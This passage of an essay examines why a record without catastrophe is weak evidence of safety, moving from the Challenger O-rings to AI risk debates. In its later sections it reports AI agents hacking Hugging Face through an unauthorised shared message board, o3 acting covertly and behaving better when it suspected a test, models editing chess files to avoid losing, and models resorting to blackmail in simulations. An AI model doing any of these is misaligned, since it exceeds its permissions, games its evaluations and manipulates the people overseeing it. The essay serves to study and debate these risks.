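Taleb and his co-authors report critics' fear that such a principle would stop people from taking reasonable risks. They answer by restricting it to systemic harm, which spreads through a connected system and cannot be undone, such as the extinction of humanity. They leave local harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They therefore want severe limits on genetically modified crops but consider the possible harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) make the same restriction in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*,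 a paper on COVID-19. They reject calls to wait for better data on a pandemic, because infections multiply and early action is cheap, but they grant that some claims about risk are frivolous, just as some lawsuits are.

The restriction doesn't fully answer the critics. Refusing an action can also risk ruin, for instance if a rejected technology would have stopped a pandemic. If both choices carry a chance of infinite loss, the argument gives no way to rank them without comparing the probabilities it leaves out. Repeating a risk also doesn't make ruin certain if the risk falls fast enough. A risk that starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with every repetition never adds up to more than 2 in 10,000.

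The point about evidence survives these objections. If a single failure would be the end, everyone sees a clean record until it happens, however large the risk is. Yet Taleb and his co-authors rely on such a record when they treat the risk from natural variation as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of variations a day for three billion years. That is a very large number of trials, but as they say, we would not be here otherwise. Nobody could have observed the other outcome, which weakens the evidence.

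### Near misses counted as successes

Disasters often follow *near misses*, events that did little harm but could have led to a disaster. People can learn from near misses before the first ruinous failure if they treat them as warnings. NASA instead took near misses as signs of safety before January 1986, when the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven.

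Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded the rings or leaked past them, which the design did not allow for. Officials took the success of those flights as evidence that the next one would be safe. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, Richard Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

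On one earlier flight the erosion had gone a third of the way through the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when somebody cut it one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a crack appears in a bridge under its normal load, the design has failed, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through the beam. Nobody understood why some flights caused more erosion than others, so nobody could rule out three times as much on the next flight.

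NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, and its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. By the exact form of the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%, and confirming the managers' figure would have taken about 300,000. The record barely favoured the managers' estimate over the engineers', because a failure rate of 1 in 100 would produce 24 flights without a loss 79% of the time. The O-ring erosion found on earlier flights was much better evidence. Feynman noted that a risk as high as the engineers' estimate should produce troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of flights, and the erosion was trouble of this kind.

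The shuttle's main engines had a clean record because of how NASA defined failure. Cracks kept appearing in the turbine blades, and by the Federal Aviation Administration's standard a cracked blade was a failure. NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed.

### When a clean record is strong evidence

A record without failures is strong evidence for a strategy when it is long enough that a bad strategy would probably have failed at least once. For example, 300 trials without a failure are reassuring if a failure rate of 1 in 100 is acceptable, but almost worthless if the rate must be no higher than 1 in a million. Trials count only if they are independent and were made under the conditions that the next trial will face. Somebody must also have been looking for failures, and must have decided what counts as one before seeing the results.

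A cap on the loss makes a record informative much sooner. If a contract capped the loss in Taleb's bet at $100, the bet would break even at a failure rate of 1 in 101, and about 300 clean plays, instead of 30,000, would bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to that level. The cap has to come from the contract, or from an understanding of how the strategy works, because clean plays cannot show that a cap exists.

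A record without failures is most informative when failures could have happened where they do no harm. Feynman praised how NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. Programmers tested each new line of code, then larger and larger sections, and then a separate group looked for faults in the finished program, as a sceptical customer would. An error at that stage hurt nobody, but NASA treated it as very serious and traced its origin. This had happened only about six times in the history of the programme. Because people had been trying to make the software fail, that record was evidence of its reliability. Some managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, which were expensive and seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman advised against it, because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

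## The argument that AI is safe because no catastrophe has happened

In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Fortune's (2025) summary, he argued that the worst prediction, of a superintelligent system that escapes human control, had not happened. He was pleased that five large American companies were competing closely. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes his caveat that the race is "highly dynamic so this could change", which resembles Solon's reason for refusing to call Croesus happy while he was still alive.

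El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that we should be more sceptical of near-term catastrophe because the predicted dangers have been absent for so long. In 1965 I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves its own design and the improved machine does the same, faster. Sixty years later, El Louadi says, nobody has observed one, or an AI with strategic awareness of its own, or a lethal flaw in an AI's goals that engineers cannot fix. Some critics of AI also point to the lack of catastrophe. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a group that campaigns against AI's harms, says that technology leaders have announced unimaginable risks for years to make their products sound powerful, and that none of those risks has come to pass.

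The argument needs three premises: that AI is in wide use and has caused no catastrophe, that a dangerous technology would probably have caused one by now, and that future systems and uses will resemble past ones.

### What the record covers

AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale people fear. But that record covers only the ways AI has been used so far and the failures that somebody noticed.

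AI has been used less extensively than the number of users suggests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also compiled about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most of these relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the methods behind modern chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor find this caution reassuring, and it is sensible, but it also means that much of AI's record without a catastrophe comes from outside the decisions where it could do the most harm.

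Failures of AI systems in use can also be hard to see. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in testing. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The harm from such a tool is spread over many patients who were already ill, so there may be no single event to report. A list of AI incidents will mostly contain events that somebody noticed, traced to an AI system and made public.

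In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the hack for several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. The investigators concentrated on one week in July and did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

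The hack was not a catastrophe, so someone who counts only catastrophes would add those days to AI's clean record. NASA made the same mistake when it counted flights with eroded O-rings as successes.

### Whether a catastrophe would have happened by now

An experiment with small AI models shows that too few trials can easily produce a clean record. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) studied how three models react when a software tool they are using fails. Mao made the tool fail at random, at eight rates from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000, and ran 240 test cells, each a combination of model, failure rate and test conditions. At the three lowest rates, each cell had 50 trials, and none of those 90 cells recorded a tool failure.

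The models had no failures to respond to, but on a graph this looked like Mao's prediction that they would stop responding to a failure once it became rare enough. Mao calls this an "empty-tail artifact". At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 50 trials without a failure is 95%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 99.5%. To learn anything about how the models react, Mao had to rerun the 90 cells and force one failure in each.

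The 90 clean cells are weaker evidence than they seem because they may not have been independent. Mao used the same random seed for all 30 cells at each failure rate. If that gave those cells the same sequence of random numbers, there were only three independent trials, and the chance that all three would be clean was 92%. If all 90 cells had been independent, the chance that all would be clean was only about 9%. The experiment shows that a record without failures can be weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't measure how dangerous AI is, because Mao set the failure rates.

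What counts as a trial for AI depends on the danger. People have had billions of conversations with chatbots, which is good evidence that an ordinary conversation does not cause a disaster. If the danger comes from each new and more capable model, there have been far fewer trials. For illustration, if each of the last 30 leading models had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 30 without one would be 74%.

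For the same reason, most of El Louadi's sixty years since 1965 are not evidence against Good's idea. Until the last few years, nobody had a machine that could usefully work on its own design, so an intelligence explosion could not have happened whether or not Good was right. Only the last few years are a test of his idea, and AI has changed most during those years.

### Whether the future will resemble the past

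In the Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses a story about a drug to answer the argument that AI is safe because no catastrophe has happened. A doctor warns a patient that nobody knows whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and each time the patient is fine. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

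Alexander thinks critics of AI safety reason like the patient. They say people worried about models trained with 10²³ calculations and then 10²⁴, and both turned out to be safe, so the current worry about 10²⁵ can be ignored. But each safe model shows only that its own "dose" was safe. The doctor said that 250 mg might be fatal, not that it would be, and someone who proposes testing a model before its release is not predicting a disaster either.

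One generation of AI models can perform very differently from the next. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. The earlier GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such a score is very weak evidence of a model's ability to practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge more than real-world skill. Even so, GPT-3.5's result would have been a very bad guide to GPT-4's.

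El Louadi's best evidence for continuity is that a standard measure of models' errors has fallen smoothly as developers increased computing power more than a millionfold. This is a better argument than the absence of catastrophe because it concerns what drives AI's progress. But a model whose ability rises smoothly can still reach a point where it can suddenly do something new, just as a steadily rising dose of a drug can become toxic.

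The drug analogy also has a weakness, because every drug is toxic at some dose, but AI will not necessarily cause a catastrophe at some level of ability. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists, and events have already proved him right about hacking. But people may also get better at controlling AI and defending against it, so the risk could fall even as the models improve.

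A good record is much stronger evidence of safety for driverless cars, because driving next month will be a lot like driving this month, crashes are hard to hide, and a crash does not end the trial for everyone else. In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was as low as that of American drivers. For injuries, which were about 70 times as common, the distance was only about 4 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour could cover the distance for injuries in about two months, but would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance for deaths. A fleet with a good injury record may therefore not have driven far enough to show that its death rate is also low. A major change to the software also weakens the case for counting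 the earlier miles at all.

### Failed prophecies

Some sceptics cite the record of people who predict disasters rather than AI's own record. The political scientist Mueller (2026) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* that after the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving unstoppably towards nuclear war. Mueller sees worry about AI as the latest in a series of such fears.

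A list of failed prophecies proves little if its author chose them because they failed. In another post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers the argument that people once feared coffee too by listing dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. To learn anything from history, we would need to know how often fears of this kind come true, and he doubts that anyone has counted. A correct prediction of human extinction could never appear on such a list, because nobody would be left to record it. Some prophecies also fail because people act on them. So little went wrong on 1 January 2000 partly because programmers had spent years repairing software.

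Alexander does think that some people who raise repeated false alarms deserve to lose our trust. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that each step carries a 2% chance of disaster or no chance at all. After three safe steps, the probability that the 2% estimate is right falls only to 48.5%. If the estimate had been 90%, that probability would have fallen to about 0.1%. So people who announced a near-certain disaster should lose our trust much faster than people who warned of a small chance.

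Mueller's best objection concerns people who now give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. He notes that if we are all still here in ten years, they will be free to say that they were 90% right. Ten safe years would indeed be weak evidence against their claim. If we think it and the claim that there is no risk are equally likely today, those years would lower the probability of theirs only from 50% to 47%. Solon's warning makes this worse because it is a reason to discount the safe years, so someone could use it to defend a claim of danger for as long as they liked.

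If Solon's warning is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is a bad reason to think AI is safe. But the warning is not evidence that AI is dangerous, because it would apply equally if AI were harmless. Anyone who claims that AI is dangerous still has to show why.

### Risk estimates and the cost of caution

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can show this with a number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from physics and the many smaller impacts. There are no similar cases for extinction by AI, and no such theory. Estimates therefore rest on judgement, and they differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by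 AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert at 0.38%.

Waiting would not show which group was right. If we first gave each estimate a 50% chance of being the better one, and humanity then reached 2100 safely, the 3% estimate would still have a 49.3% chance of being the better one.

The forecasters' records on other questions do not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that under the Brier score, a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better. So a person who exaggerates tiny risks can have an excellent record, just as a trader who hides them can. Another popular method, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event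 impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a high figure.

This is a strong argument against basing a law on a figure such as 10%, and it also counts against basing one on zero. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) asks whether people who dismiss the danger are confident the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable and thinks uncertainty with so much at stake calls for caution and research.

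Critics reply that the same reasoning would forbid any new technology, since none starts out with a long record of safety. This is a fair objection to the precautionary rule that Taleb and his co-authors proposed for threats to humanity as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic restrictions also do harm, for example to companies that rely on openly available models, and that they will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But heeding Solon's warning does not require giving up a technology. The household with the boiler, for example, could have kept its heating on and paid $200 a year for an inspection.

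There are also good reasons to doubt predictions of extinction even without relying on the fact that no catastrophe has happened. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already doing harm and carries many risks, but objects that nobody has explained in convincing detail how even a superintelligent and hostile machine would kill every human being. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules and slow-moving institutions to limit how quickly AI spreads through high-stakes work, which would give people time to correct mistakes. Like a contract that caps the loss on a bet, these limits are a reason to expect limited losses, and others can check whether they exist. The agents that hacked Hugging Face count against this argument because they were still being tested, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's risks to come mainly from its use in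 the world.

### Evidence that can come before a catastrophe

Claims about AI's danger are easier to test when they imply something about smaller events. Feynman tested the engineers' estimate of the shuttle's risk this way, by comparing it with the near failures on earlier flights. If AI agents are likely to escape control, people who look hard should find milder cases first, and the Hugging Face hack may be one. If people with full access searched for years and found no such cases, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

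Researchers can also measure how often a model misbehaves in tests where it can do no damage. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3 model in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), counting how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information that mattered to its task. After they trained the model to reason about rules against such behaviour, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. The failures were common enough before training that the researchers could measure the change without waiting years.

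The trained model's output also referred more often to the possibility of a test. The researchers found that treating a situation as a test made the model less likely to act covertly, so this may account for part of the improvement. If a model behaves well because it treats a situation as a test, its results don't show how it will behave in ordinary use, however many tests it passes.

Experiments that test what causes a behaviour can help researchers anticipate it in situations that have not come up yet. Mao describes a Palisade Research study in which AI models played chess from losing positions against a powerful program. Some models built to reason at length, including OpenAI's o1-preview, often edited the game's files instead of accepting defeat. Older models tried this only after a hint that normal play would not succeed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested models from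 several developers in simulated companies. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail, and how often they did so varied substantially with the threat they faced and the options they had. By changing one condition at a time, researchers can learn what causes the behaviour, much as Aristotle asked what made a life go well instead of waiting to see how it ended.

Developers can gather some of this evidence before everyone depends on a system. In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a limited group, or publishes a weaker version first, and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the full model in November. Doctors use the same method when they raise a dose in steps, and in both cases it can miss rare harms. A thousand early users will probably not see a failure that happens once in a million uses.

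A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to produce safety cases. The developer has to explain what would prevent a disaster or limit its size, not just point out that none has happened, so a critic can challenge the explanation without waiting for a disaster.

Some American states now also require developers to report failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. How much regulators learn will depend on what counts as an incident, just as the safety record of the shuttle's engines depended on whether cracked blades counted as failures.
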